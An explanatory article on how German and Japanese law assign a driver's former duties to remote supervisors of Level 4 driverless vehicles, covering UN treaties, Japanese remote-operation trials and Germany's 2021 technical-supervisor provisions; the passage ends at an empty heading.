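# Remote technical supervisors under the German and Japanese Level 4 driving laws

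## What changes in law when a car has no driver

A remote technical supervisor oversees driverless vehicles on public roads, usually from a control room. Germany added the role to its Road Traffic Act in 2021 as the technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*). Japan has had a close counterpart, the operation supervisor (*tokutei jidō unkō shuninsha*), since 2023. In both countries, a bus or car may run without a driver only if someone fills this role.

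A Level 4 vehicle needs no one to drive it. Legislators still wanted a person assigned to it, partly because traffic law had given drivers many duties besides driving, and partly because international treaties require every vehicle to have a driver.

### Levels 3 and 4

Engineers and legislators share the vocabulary of a 2021 standard, SAE International and ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives, with more or less help, and must watch the road the whole time. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all of the driving while it is active, including steering, controlling speed, watching for and reacting to other road users, planning manoeuvres and signalling.

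At Levels 3 and 4, the automated system drives only under set conditions, which can be very narrow. In *特定自動運行に係る許可制度の創設について*, a set of slides from the National Police Agency on Japan's new permit system, Ito (2022) gave the example of a small passenger service in the town of Eiheiji. The vehicle had to be on its electromagnetic guide line and travelling at 12 km/h or less, in tolerable weather, on a road free of ice, with no emergency vehicle nearby.

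Levels 3 and 4 differ in who must respond when a vehicle reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for or something in it breaks. A Level 3 system prompts a human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. The human then either drives on or brings the vehicle to a safe stop. A Level 4 system has to manage the safe stop itself, and its designers may even prevent humans from taking over that task if they think a takeover would raise the risk of a crash.

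Unlike Level 3, Level 4 requires a guarantee that the car can handle a failure without a human. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee behind the standard, explained the difference in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). After a failure, a Level 3 car may well pull over by itself when there is a hard shoulder, but it may not cope if the same failure happens on a bridge without one. It still needs a human in reserve, so it remains at Level 3.

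The technical name for the safe stop is the minimal-risk condition. The standard defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In one of its examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, steers to the shoulder, parks and summons help. But the definition also allows a vehicle to stop in its lane.

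The law professor Bryant Walker Smith objected to that latitude in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022). If the minimal-risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage at the time, Smith argued, then every system that can stop achieves it, and Level 3 disappears as a category. Smith proposed distinguishing the stop a system can achieve from the stop it should be expected to achieve. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best anyone could do. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, the car is still mechanically able to reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane counts as a failure of the driving system, though perhaps a forgivable one. Smith conceded that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw; it is unclear, for example, which side a brake actuator falls on. Wherever that line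 is drawn, a vehicle can do what its designers intended and still block a live lane, with nobody inside who can move it.

### Three things a person can do from a distance

The first task is monitoring, which means watching the vehicles and the service and noticing when something is wrong. At Level 4 the system watches the road for hazards, so the person monitoring checks on the vehicle rather than the road. Japan makes monitoring central to the job, while Germany does not require its supervisor to watch constantly, provided that the vehicle can raise an alert.

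A remote worker can also advise a vehicle or approve what it proposes to do. The British standards body BSI (2023) calls this remote assistance and treats it as a response to particular events. Its definition excludes driving, the safe stop and any urgent intervention to prevent a crash. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), an industry group, similarly defines remote assistance as guidance or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle. The German manoeuvre release, in which the supervisor approves a manoeuvre that the vehicle then carries out, is a form of remote assistance.

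Remote driving differs from technical supervision because a remote driver steers and brakes the car over a data link, and so is in substance still its driver.

Wendling illustrated the boundary with a car that is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and can pass only by crossing a solid centre line into the oncoming lane. The car signals to the fleet's operations centre. If someone there uses a joystick to drive it round the obstacle, that is remote driving, and Wendling would class the car as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car makes the pass itself, that is remote assistance and the car is Level 4. The standard is a little looser, since it allows a Level 4 vehicle to have the option of a remote driver, provided the vehicle can reach a minimal-risk condition without one.

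### What a driver does besides drive

The levels measure driving and nothing else. Traffic law asks for a good deal more, and much of it is in the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the treaty known as the Vienna Convention:

- **Obeying officials.** Road users must promptly follow the instructions of an officer directing traffic, and those instructions override signs, signals and the ordinary rules.
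- **Securing a stopped vehicle.** Drivers may not leave a vehicle without taking precautions against accidents and unauthorised use. On a motorway, a driver whose vehicle has to stop must try to get it off the carriageway and, failing that, warn approaching traffic at a distance. In practice someone walks back along the road with a warning triangle.
- **Acting after an accident.** Those involved must stop, keep the site safe, preserve the traces if anyone is dead or badly hurt, and identify themselves on request. Where there are injuries they must also notify the police and wait for them. Germany opted out of this last provision, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Road Traffic*, so any such duty on a German driver comes from German law.
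- **Helping the injured.** The Convention takes this duty for granted and leaves its content to each country.
- **Looking after passengers.** The treaty is thin here, with rules on seat belts, on opening doors safely and on overcrowding. Anyone who has watched a bus driver deal with a fall or a lost child knows that the real job is larger.

Software can take over some of this. A camera may recognise a raised arm, and a vehicle can switch on its own hazard lights. Ito's slides sorted the rules by how far a machine could comply with them alone. The driving system would follow routine rules, such as traffic signals and speed limits, and the transport ministry could check this by technical inspection. Another group contained rules that call for judgement on the spot, such as making way for an emergency vehicle, and rules unrelated to driving, above all the duties after an accident under Article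 72 of Japan's Road Traffic Act. The agency concluded that a system could not satisfy the rules in this group on its own, so approving the vehicle would never be enough and somebody would also have to examine the people and organisation behind it.

Without a driver, it is hard to say who owes these duties, because the Convention addresses most of them to "the driver". The system is not a person and cannot give first aid or a witness statement. Under the SAE and ISO standard, passengers in a driverless vehicle are neither its drivers nor on standby to drive it. The accident rules also cover any "other road-user" involved, and one could try to argue that this includes passengers. But it would be strange to leave the duty with them, and an empty vehicle has none.

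Engineers had seen the problem, and the same standard lists "fleet operations" functions, including handling emergencies, answering customers' requests, dealing with breakdowns and acting as the responsible agent towards police and rescue services. But the standard is voluntary and does not make any particular person responsible for these functions, so only legislation could impose that duty.

### Two treaties that require a driver

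Legislation then faced an obstacle in international law. Japan is bound by the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, and Germany by the 1968 Vienna Convention, which it ratified in 1978. Article 8 of the Geneva Convention, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on Road Traffic* (1958), says that every vehicle "shall have a driver" and requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Article 8 of the Vienna Convention contains nearly the same two rules.

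Both treaties define a driver as a person. Geneva's definition covers anyone who drives a vehicle or is "in actual physical control" of it, while Vienna's covers any person who drives. Neither requires the driver to be inside the vehicle, so someone driving remotely could qualify. A person who occasionally approves a manoeuvre while the machine does the rest is much harder to classify as a driver, because that person cannot control the vehicle "at all times" in any ordinary sense.

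Not every government read the texts so strictly. The British government maintained in the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) that both conventions were already flexible enough for automated vehicles. But Britain had its own plans to protect, and the parties to the Vienna Convention later amended it, which suggests that some of them wanted a firmer legal basis.

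The first step came in September 2018, when the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body responsible for the two conventions, adopted a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles. UNECE's *Resolution on the deployment of highly and fully automated vehicles* (2018) offers guidance to the parties to both treaties, including Germany and Japan. According to UN News' *UN resolution paves way for mass use of driverless cars* (2018), it recommends, among other things, that such vehicles put road safety first, tolerate users' mistakes, cope with unforeseen situations and allow people to deactivate them safely. The resolution is not binding and did not change Article 8.

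The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the Vienna Convention and the 2018 resolution as the reasons for introducing a natural person as technical supervisor. It singles out deactivation, which requires a human who can switch the vehicle off.

The forum later agreed on a binding change, a new Article 34bis for the Vienna Convention, in September 2020. The article treats the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system, provided that the system complies with domestic technical rules and any applicable international ones, and that its operation complies with domestic law. The UN circulated the text on 14 January 2021. Under the treaty's procedure, the amendment would pass unless at least a third of the parties objected or called for a conference within twelve months. Fewer than a third did so,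 and Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, gives 14 July 2022 as the date of entry into force.

By then the German act was almost a year old. Germany had drafted it under the unamended Article 8, which helps to explain why the act is so careful to keep a human involved. As the British memorandum describes it, Article 34bis does not require this, and each country decides how to ensure that somebody fulfils the driver's former duties.

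The amendment did not help Japan, because Japan is not a party to the Vienna Convention and the Geneva Convention has not been amended. The British memorandum reports no pressure for a change among the Geneva parties. Japan's driverless services therefore still depend on an interpretation of the 1949 Geneva text, or on the general tolerance of the other parties.

More recent UN work has dealt mainly with the vehicle. On 24 June 2026 another UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They take effect in January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) lists duties for manufacturers, who must test their systems rigorously, submit their safety management to audits,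 monitor vehicles in use and record data. Traffic law governs who waits for the police after a crash, and the UN's work in that area is at an earlier stage. The programme for the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) lists a session on automated vehicles in traffic for 9 December 2025.

### The responsibility gap

When a car has no driver, there may be nobody to blame for a crash. Suppose a driverless minibus turns across a cycle lane because its software predicted that an approaching cyclist would slow down, and the cyclist is badly hurt. The engineers wrote the software years earlier and tested it as the rules required, the operator maintained the vehicle properly, and the person in the control room received no alert. If a human had been driving, people would ask whether the driver had looked. Here a machine made the decision, and no human seems fairly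 answerable for it. Writers on the ethics of automation call this a responsibility gap. The cyclist may well be compensated even if nobody did wrong. *In pole position*, by the law firm Ashurst, points out that under German law the injured person can no longer claim from a driver but can still claim from the vehicle's keeper, who is liable without fault. It is disputed whether a supervisor can fairly be held responsible in the driver's place or would merely take the blame.

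Germany requires the vehicle's keeper, meaning whoever runs it on their own account, to provide a technical supervisor. This must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres. The supervisor does not drive the vehicle or have to watch it constantly. Japan requires the holder of an operating permit to appoint an operation supervisor, who monitors the service from a control room or on board. After an accident, this supervisor must alert the fire service, report to the police and send someone to the scene.

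## 2016 to 2020: a remote driver instead of a driver on board

Before Germany and Japan created the role of supervisor, both required a driver. Japan let the driver work from a control room, while Germany let the driver look away from the road but not leave the seat. In both countries a human was still responsible for the vehicle at all times, so traffic law could stay largely the same.

### The driver moves to a control room

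Japan's National Police Agency changed very little with its first guidelines for tests on public roads, issued in May 2016. Companies could test automated vehicles anywhere without a permit if the vehicle met the ordinary safety standards, obeyed traffic law and had a licensed person in the driver's seat. That person had to watch the road and the vehicle constantly. They could rest their hands in their lap on a quiet road with good visibility, but the police wanted their hands on or right next to the wheel on a busy one. If there was an accident or an offence, the person in the seat was responsible as the driver.

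The government, however, wanted driverless passenger services in time for the 2020 Tokyo Olympics. One obstacle was that the vehicle safety standards were written for vehicles with a driver on board. The transport ministry introduced exemptions for test vehicles in February 2017, according to *Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa Partners. To deal with traffic law, the police issued criteria on 1 June 2017 that allowed tests with no driver on board under a road-use permit, the kind they also issue for roadworks and street festivals.

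Under the criteria, each moving vehicle had one "remote monitor and operator" (*enkaku kanshi sōsasha*), who watched or controlled it from elsewhere and had all the duties of a driver under the Road Traffic Act. Video and sound had to give the operator as good a grasp of the vehicle's surroundings and the road ahead as an ordinary driver has. The operator also needed precise control of the brakes, a full licence for that class of vehicle and, when necessary, a view of the interior and a way to talk to anyone inside. Before the trial, one of the operators took the vehicle along the whole route in something like a driving test, normally with a police examiner on board.

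The police expected the radio link to be slow at times and occasionally to fail. Organisers had to choose routes where the signal would not normally drop out, and the vehicle had to stop safely by itself if the response time exceeded a set limit. Its speed was also capped so that it could stop within the distance an ordinary car needs at the road's speed limit. For a limit of 50 km/h, the police table gives 24.48 metres, assuming a dry road and a driver who takes 0.75 seconds to brake. On the same assumptions, an extra half-second of delay in the link would lower the permitted speed to about 42 km/h.

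One operator could run several vehicles, but only after each had completed a trial on its own at the same location. The operator had to be able to follow the pictures and sound from all of them at once. Organisers also needed a plan for when the operator took control of one vehicle and could no longer attend to the rest, such as having the others stop automatically or a colleague step in.

The criteria were less detailed about what should happen after an accident. The operator had to alert the fire service and the police, then ask the people in the vehicle to help the injured and protect the scene. The organiser also had to be able to send someone quickly, but only if the police requested it in an urgent case.

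In September 2019 the National Police Agency extended the permit system to vehicles with controls other than a steering wheel and pedals, as recorded in its *NPA Guidelines for Public Road Testing of Automated Driving*. By then companies had tested remote operation in Tokyo and four other prefectures, according to a police exhibition panel.

### What a bus driver's absence leaves undone

Services that carried paying passengers also fell under a second law, the Road Transportation Act. On 26 June 2019 the transport ministry published a guideline for bus and taxi companies that wanted to run services in limited areas with no driver on board. Passengers were to be as safe and as well served as with a driver in the vehicle. The remote operator had a driver's duties under this act too, and needed a second-class licence, which Japan requires for driving paying passengers.

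The ministry noted that Japanese buses used to carry a driver and a conductor, until companies gave the conductor's work to the driver. With no driver on board, companies had to find another way to do both jobs, including making sure that passengers were clear of the doors, keeping them in their seats, assisting disabled passengers and dealing with complaints. Automated systems might also brake hard for a plastic bag blowing across the road, so the ministry suggested that companies consider not allowing passengers to stand.

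It also listed emergencies that a company had to be ready for, such as a passenger becoming disorderly or the vehicle getting stuck on a level crossing. In the second case, someone has to lead the passengers to safety and protect the approaching train. Companies could put a member of staff on board or prepare to handle emergencies remotely, which included getting people to the scene quickly. Until the remote arrangements were ready, staff had to ride along, so a company with one remote operator per vehicle could end up paying two people per vehicle instead of one driver.

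The guideline treated true Level 4 separately, as a future service with neither a driver nor a remote operator. The ministry assumed that even a service with no staff on board would need someone at a distance who knew what was happening in an emergency. It withdrew the guideline in May 2023, once the Level 4 permit system was in force.

### Level 3 comes to the control room

Japan's Level 3 amendment to the Road Traffic Act took effect on 1 April 2020. It let drivers use approved automated driving equipment only under the conditions set for it. As City-Yuwa Partners explain, a driver could make phone calls or watch videos as long as the vehicle was in good order and the driver was able to take over. The driver still could not drink alcohol or move the seat out of reach of the controls. Deliberately using the equipment outside its conditions carried up to three months in prison or a fine of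 up to 50,000 yen.

Honda's Level 3 car, on sale from March 2021, could start driving itself only at under 30 km/h on motorways and similar roads, according to Tada's *Efforts of Road Transport Bureau, MLIT For the Realization of Automated Driving*.

According to a prefectural police circular from October 2020, using Level 3 equipment still counted as driving, but the driver did not have to watch the road constantly while it was working properly. The police applied the same idea to remote operators in the September 2020 revision of the permit criteria. A remote operator with approved Level 3 equipment could monitor the vehicle "as needed", but still had to be able to intervene immediately.

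In other respects the revision was stricter. Operators had to be trained, and those carrying paying passengers needed the second-class licence under these rules as well. Organisers had to plan for an operator falling ill or the control room losing power. An assistant could press the emergency stop button, but the operator alone had the legal duties of the driver. Permits normally lasted no more than six months, which suited an experiment better than a bus service. In December 2020 the police clarified that regular services could have longer permits, according to the 警察庁 progress report *規制改革実施計画（令和２年７月17日）に対する現在の取組状況* (2020).

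Eiheiji was the first place to combine all this. A public research institute, AIST (産総研 in Japanese), had converted Yamaha electric carts to follow a guide wire along about 2 km of a disused railway line, now a path for cyclists and pedestrians. In a trial service that began in December 2020, one remote operator ran three carts, each with a safety attendant in the back seat. The ministry approved the carts at Level 3 on 5 March 2021. Regular service began on 25 March with no attendants on board, and the remote operator no longer had to watch constantly.

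The ministry's record of the exemptions shows that the project had to address vehicle standards for the driver's seat, ventilation, fire resistance and doors as if the control room were a driver's cab. The driver's seat was indoors, so it would not suffer the impact of a crash. The furnishings were not flame-resistant, so staff would keep fire away from them. The room had a doorway instead of a vehicle door. The more practical safeguards were four cameras outside each cart, one inside, and two communication lines that the system could switch between.

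The service reported no near misses, but in 産総研's *2022年度に限定エリア・車両での遠隔監視のみ（レベル４）で自動運転サービスの実現に向けた取組* (2021), a presentation from that September, its developers judged that Level 3 had not yet saved as much work as they had hoped or made the service sustainable. The carts ran without anyone on board only at weekends and on public holidays. On weekdays they ran at Level 2 with drivers. The remote operator's role was only part of the problem. A research institute had built most of the equipment, and the developers did not consider it reliable or durable enough for commercial use.

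### Germany keeps the driver in the seat

Germany legislated for Level 3 earlier, with an amendment to the Road Traffic Act that the Bundestag passed on 30 March 2017. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Weltweit erstes Gesetz zum automatisierten Fahren heute im Bundestag beschlossen* (2017), a press release from one of the governing parties, called it the first law of its kind in the world. Under paragraph 4 of the Act's new section 1a, reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, anyone who activates the automated function and uses it to control the vehicle is a driver, even if they are not steering by hand.

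Section 1b let this driver turn away from the traffic and the controls while remaining *wahrnehmungsbereit*, alert enough to notice a signal. The driver had to take over without delay when the system prompted it or when obvious circumstances showed, even without a prompt, that the function was no longer suitable. The federal government's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021) explained that "without delay" meant without culpable hesitation, to be judged case by case. The system had to obey traffic rules, allow the driver to override it at any time and give sufficient warning before a handover.

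*Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2016), the comments on the draft by Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, criticised the lack of a definition both for a timely request, which left unclear how much warning was sufficient, and for the "intended use" of the function. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, also called for unambiguous rules on responsibility, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017). Clear rules matter because a driver who has legitimately looked away is badly placed to notice the obvious circumstances but may still be blamed for missing them.

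The act's phrase "highly or fully automated" driving caused some confusion about which levels it covered. The government's 2021 report equated the phrase with Levels 3 and 4, but the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) concluded in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that the provisions cover only Level 3. Under either reading, section 1b is of no use to an empty vehicle, because it depends on a driver who can take the controls.

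Few people used the new freedom. By April 2021 Germany had licensed no cars under section 1a. The government pointed out that the first international technical rule for such a system had come into force only that January, and that it covered only motorway driving at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz and BMW later obtained approvals, but the research service reports that in early 2026 they announced they were dropping Level 3 because of high costs and weak demand.

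Small automated shuttles developed separately. One ran on public roads in the Bavarian spa town of Bad Birnbach from 2017. Like other German shuttles of the period, it needed exemptions from the ordinary vehicle rules and carried an attendant who could stop it or take manual control. In its 2021 bill to the Bundestag, the government noted that tests of driverless vehicles were already possible and that the next step was regular operation.

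### Why a standby driver could not serve Level 4

Employing someone who must be ready to drive at any moment is expensive. Japan's remote operators needed the same licence as bus drivers, so remote operation did little to help companies short of bus drivers. Ryousuke Abe, a researcher at the Japan Transport and Tourism Research Institute, warned in an April 2019 talk that rising monitoring costs could keep bus and taxi companies from adopting automated vehicles.

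Giving each operator more vehicles saves labour, and at Eiheiji one operator had three. But Level 3 relies on a human to respond promptly, and if two vehicles need help at the same moment, one has to wait. That was tolerable at Eiheiji because a cart that left its permitted conditions sounded an alarm and stopped, and the carts ran at 12 km/h on a cycle path, where a stationary cart endangers hardly anyone. In effect, the carts were already doing what Level 4 requires, on a route where it was easy. For a bus in 50 km/h traffic, simply stopping might not be safe, and the operator might be busy with another bus.

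The radio link was a further problem. No operator can guarantee that it will work when a vehicle gets into difficulty, so the police had insisted on an automatic stop from the start. If the vehicle has to reach safety by itself whenever the link fails, it makes sense to design it to do so whenever it gets into difficulty, and then nobody needs to wait at the controls. The Level 4 approval of the Eiheiji carts in March 2023 was based on this principle and required no driver, on board or remote.

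Remote driving is still useful, mainly for moving a vehicle that has stopped in the wrong place, when a few seconds' delay matters much less. When Japanese police revised the test criteria in April 2023, they provided for someone to drive such a vehicle remotely after its Level 4 run has ended. That person is legally driving, and may need a road-use permit as well as the Level 4 permit. Germany later regulated remote driving in a separate ordinance.

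## 2021 and 2022: Germany creates the technical supervisor

On 9 March 2021 the German federal government sent the Bundestag a bill to allow driverless vehicles into regular service without a standby driver. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), came with a memorandum explaining each provision. It added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act, which created the technical supervisor. The transport committee amended the bill in May. According to the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the version then sent to the chamber of the states, the Bundestag adopted the committee's changes and left the rest of the bill unchanged. The act is dated 12 July 2021 and took effect later that month.

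Nobody could use the new rules immediately, because the act left most technical requirements and procedures to an ordinance. The transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) acknowledged in its draft of that ordinance, *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), that the act would have no practical effect without it. Technical supervisors could not start work under the act until the ministry's final text, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), came into force on 1 July 2022.

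### Approving the vehicle and the roads

Before a driverless vehicle may enter regular service, it needs a licence for its design, approval for the roads it will use and an ordinary registration with a number plate.

The manufacturer applies to the KBA, the Federal Motor Transport Authority, for the licence. Under the ordinance, the application includes the operating manual, safety concepts for malfunctions and for hacking, a catalogue of test scenarios and a declaration that the vehicle meets the technical requirements even as its parts age. The vehicle must detect other road users, animals and objects, predict how they will move, and brake or swerve accordingly. Its predictions must assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, about as hard as a good car can brake on a dry road. The KBA checks the documents, tests the security measures on a vehicle that the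 manufacturer supplies free of charge, and can later demand access to the software. It must revoke the licence if it cannot rule out a danger to life or limb, and a manufacturer who contests the decision must keep the vehicles off the road in the meantime.

An EU type approval for automated vehicles can now replace the German licence under the current text of the act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909).

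The vehicle's keeper applies for approval of the operating area, marking the roads on a digital map and describing the service. The application goes to the authority that the state has designated, or to the federal motorway company for motorways under federal administration. The Bundesrat had wanted to delete the state authorities from this rule, according to a Bundestag paper on the bill, but the Bundestag kept them and added the federal bodies. One approval can cover several vehicles of the same design.

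The authority must establish that the vehicle can handle these particular roads and that the road infrastructure suits it. The service also must not endanger people significantly more than local traffic already does. The KBA applies a stricter test on paper, since it may license a vehicle only if its operation endangers nobody. No motor traffic literally meets that standard, so the comparison with local traffic is probably more usable.

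If a vehicle cannot cope with a certain kind of road, its operating area usually excludes such roads. The German federal government gave the examples of level crossings without barriers and places where farm and forest tracks join the road. A keeper must also prove that the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres at all times throughout the area, so a street with poor mobile coverage may be unsuitable even if the vehicle could drive along it.

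In the 2021 bill, the government expected administering the new procedures to cost states and municipalities about €400,000 a year. By February 2022, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr had raised the estimate to €6.3 million.

Section 1k allows the armed forces, police, intelligence services, fire brigades, rescue services and road maintenance authorities to depart from these rules. Their vehicles must be built or equipped for official tasks, and the departures must go no further than those tasks require.

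### Why the supervisor must be a natural person

Section 1d(3) defines the technical supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and release manoeuvres for it. The definition does not require the supervisor to work for the keeper, sit in a control room or be near the vehicle.

Germany created the role of technical supervisor partly because of the treaties. The German federal government read the 2018 UN resolution as permitting driverless vehicles if somebody could deactivate them, from inside the vehicle or from any distance. A driver can always stop an ordinary car, and the power to deactivate a driverless one preserves that much human control.

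The treaty argument explains why someone must be able to switch the system off. The government gave a different reason for not letting a company take on the job and leave the details to its staff. It wanted no institution in the role, so that an organisation's internal arrangements could not get in the way of the supervisor's duties. It may have had in mind a case where a stranded bus requests help and two departments each assume that the other is dealing with it.

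Although the technical supervisor must be a human being, the Bundestag's transport committee predicted that keepers would hire a commercial provider with several employees. In the report on its amendments, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), the committee also recognized that an injured person would then find it hard to discover how the supervisor had reacted at the moment of the accident. An outsider may therefore have trouble finding out which employee was supervising the vehicle. The industry association Bitkom has since asked for legal persons to be eligible as supervisors, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026).

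### Manoeuvre release, step by step

The most distinctive part of the technical supervisor's job arises when traffic rules conflict with common sense. In one of the Bundesregierung's examples, which resembles Wendling's double-parked car, something is blocking a lane and the only way past is over a solid centre line. Human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round, but a driverless vehicle has to obey the traffic rules in full. The government did not expect the early systems to judge when breaking a rule was acceptable.

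Section 1e(2) sets out what the vehicle must do instead:

1. It puts itself into the minimal-risk condition, because it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres that would let it continue, such as passing the obstacle on the other side of the road.
3. It sends the supervisor data on the situation, so that the supervisor can decide whether to release the proposed manoeuvre.
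4. After a release, it carries out the manoeuvre itself.

The committee rewrote the definition of the minimal-risk condition. The vehicle must stop in the safest place possible, switch on its hazard lights and provide the greatest possible safety for its passengers, other road users and third parties. The government's draft had left out passengers, which was odd because the law was written largely with passenger shuttles in mind. The definition is narrower than the one in the SAE and ISO standard.

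When the vehicle cannot handle a situation for other reasons, section 1e(3) lets the supervisor specify a manoeuvre, provided that the vehicle can request one in good time and then perform it unaided. The government gave two examples: a traffic light stuck on red because of a fault, and a vehicle stopped on the hard shoulder that could creep to the next lay-by, where passengers can get out more safely. It expected the vehicle to be stationary and secure in most such cases. The provision does not cover brief disturbances while driving, such as a pedestrian stepping out, which the vehicle must handle on its own everywhere in its operating area.

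The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse it and remain in, or return to, the minimal-risk condition. The supervisor may not approve a dangerous manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes.

The software applies the traffic rules, and the technical supervisor decides when a situation justifies an exception. According to the government, the supervisor declares a manoeuvre permissible in a particular case even though it would normally break a rule. A programmed list of exceptions would have been simpler, but the manufacturer would then have decided in advance when its vehicles could cross a solid line.

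Both checks may rely on the same information, which would weaken the protection. If the sensors miss an oncoming motorcycle, the vehicle may propose to pull out and the supervisor may see nothing wrong in the data. Good camera images would help, since a person may spot what the software has misclassified, but the act requires only that the data allow the supervisor to assess the situation.

### Warnings, the off switch and the radio link

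The vehicle must also report any impairment of its functions to the supervisor immediately. It must recognise its system limits and go into the minimal-risk condition when it reaches one, develops a serious fault or comes to the edge of the operating area. The German government deliberately left "system limits" undefined because it expected manufacturers to build vehicles of differing ability.

When the vehicle needs a release or a deactivation, it must signal this visibly, audibly or in some other perceptible way, with sufficient time to spare. The act does not define sufficient time. The Level 3 law was just as vague, but this vagueness matters less for a release because the vehicle is normally standing still.

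The technical supervisor can deactivate the automated driving function at any time. The vehicle keeps its power and must then put itself into the minimal-risk condition, which may mean driving on to a safe place, for example from the middle of a junction. Deactivation therefore depends on much of the automation still working.

Passengers can use it too. Consumer representatives suggested this after the government had introduced the bill, and the committee agreed, describing the control as an emergency stop that would make passengers feel safer. On a bus with nobody in charge on board, it also lets them respond to something that neither the vehicle nor the supervisor has noticed, such as another passenger collapsing.

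Finally, the vehicle needs stable radio links that are protected against unauthorised interference. The government wanted redundancy, so that if one connection fails, another remains. If the required connection breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to it, the vehicle must go into the minimal-risk condition. This applies even if the vehicle is driving faultlessly and the supervisor has had nothing to do for hours, because it may not continue without a supervisor within reach.

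### The supervisor's four duties

Section 1f(2) lists the supervisor's duties, and each of them responds to something that the vehicle has signalled or done.

The supervisor's first duty is to assess an alternative manoeuvre and release the vehicle for it. The government's draft required the supervisor to release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and supplied enough data to judge the situation. Read literally, this applied even if the supervisor had judged the manoeuvre dangerous. The wording changed in committee. Under the act as passed, the supervisor must assess the manoeuvre first, and the duty to release it applies only if it does not endanger road safety. If the data are too poor for a judgement, the supervisor has no duty to release the manoeuvre and the vehicle stays where it is.

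The supervisor must also deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. "Without delay" is the standard that already applied to Level 3 drivers.

Third, the supervisor has to evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own functioning and take the measures road safety requires. The act leaves the supervisor to judge how serious a signal is. A degraded sensor, for instance, might be harmless on a dry afternoon but a reason to end the service in fog.

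The last duty covers some of what a driver used to do after a breakdown. Whenever the vehicle goes into the minimal-risk condition, whether the vehicle or the supervisor brought about the stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and arrange what is needed to make the traffic safe. The Bundesregierung explained that the supervisor should tell passengers what has happened and how to behave, make sure that the hazard lights are on and the vehicle does not obstruct traffic, and make an emergency call if necessary. The supervisor must also speak to other road users, the police or the rescue services if the situation requires it.

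These duties can easily coincide. When a vehicle stops because it cannot lawfully pass a parked van, it is in the minimal-risk condition and is also requesting a release. The supervisor then has to talk to the passengers while studying the oncoming lane. Bus drivers meet such obstructions every day, so the overlap affects how many vehicles one person can handle, a number the act does not set.

### No constant watching and no steering

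Section 1e(2) requires the vehicle to be able to drive without the supervisor permanently monitoring it. The federal government stated that the supervisor has no duty to monitor the vehicle constantly, and described the task as an *Evidenzkontrolle*, a check limited to what is evident. The equipment must alert the supervisor to anything that calls for action, and the supervisor must be ready to respond at any time.

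It makes sense not to require constant attention from the technical supervisor, because people are poor at watching for rare events and a Level 4 vehicle is supposed to be safe without their help. Such a requirement would have recreated the remote driver of the Japanese trials.

The drawback is that the supervisor depends on the vehicle to detect its own mistakes. If a minibus misjudges a cyclist and sends no alert, its supervisor has nothing to react to and has breached none of the four duties. Section 1f(2) also does not expressly require the supervisor to deactivate a vehicle if something alarming appears on a screen before the vehicle signals. A sensible supervisor would do so, and has the power to do so at any time, but the listed duty arises only when the vehicle signals.

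Steering is no part of the role either, since the vehicle itself carries out even a manoeuvre that the supervisor has specified.

The remote supervisor who checks on a vehicle only when it sends an alert is meant for vehicles that have already passed their tests. While a manufacturer is still developing an autonomous driving function, section 1i requires a technical supervisor to be on the spot and monitor the vehicle permanently. The government wanted this person to be able to override the system as well as deactivate it, and it expressly ruled out overriding from a distance. In return, test vehicles do not need an approved operating area.

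### What the keeper has to arrange

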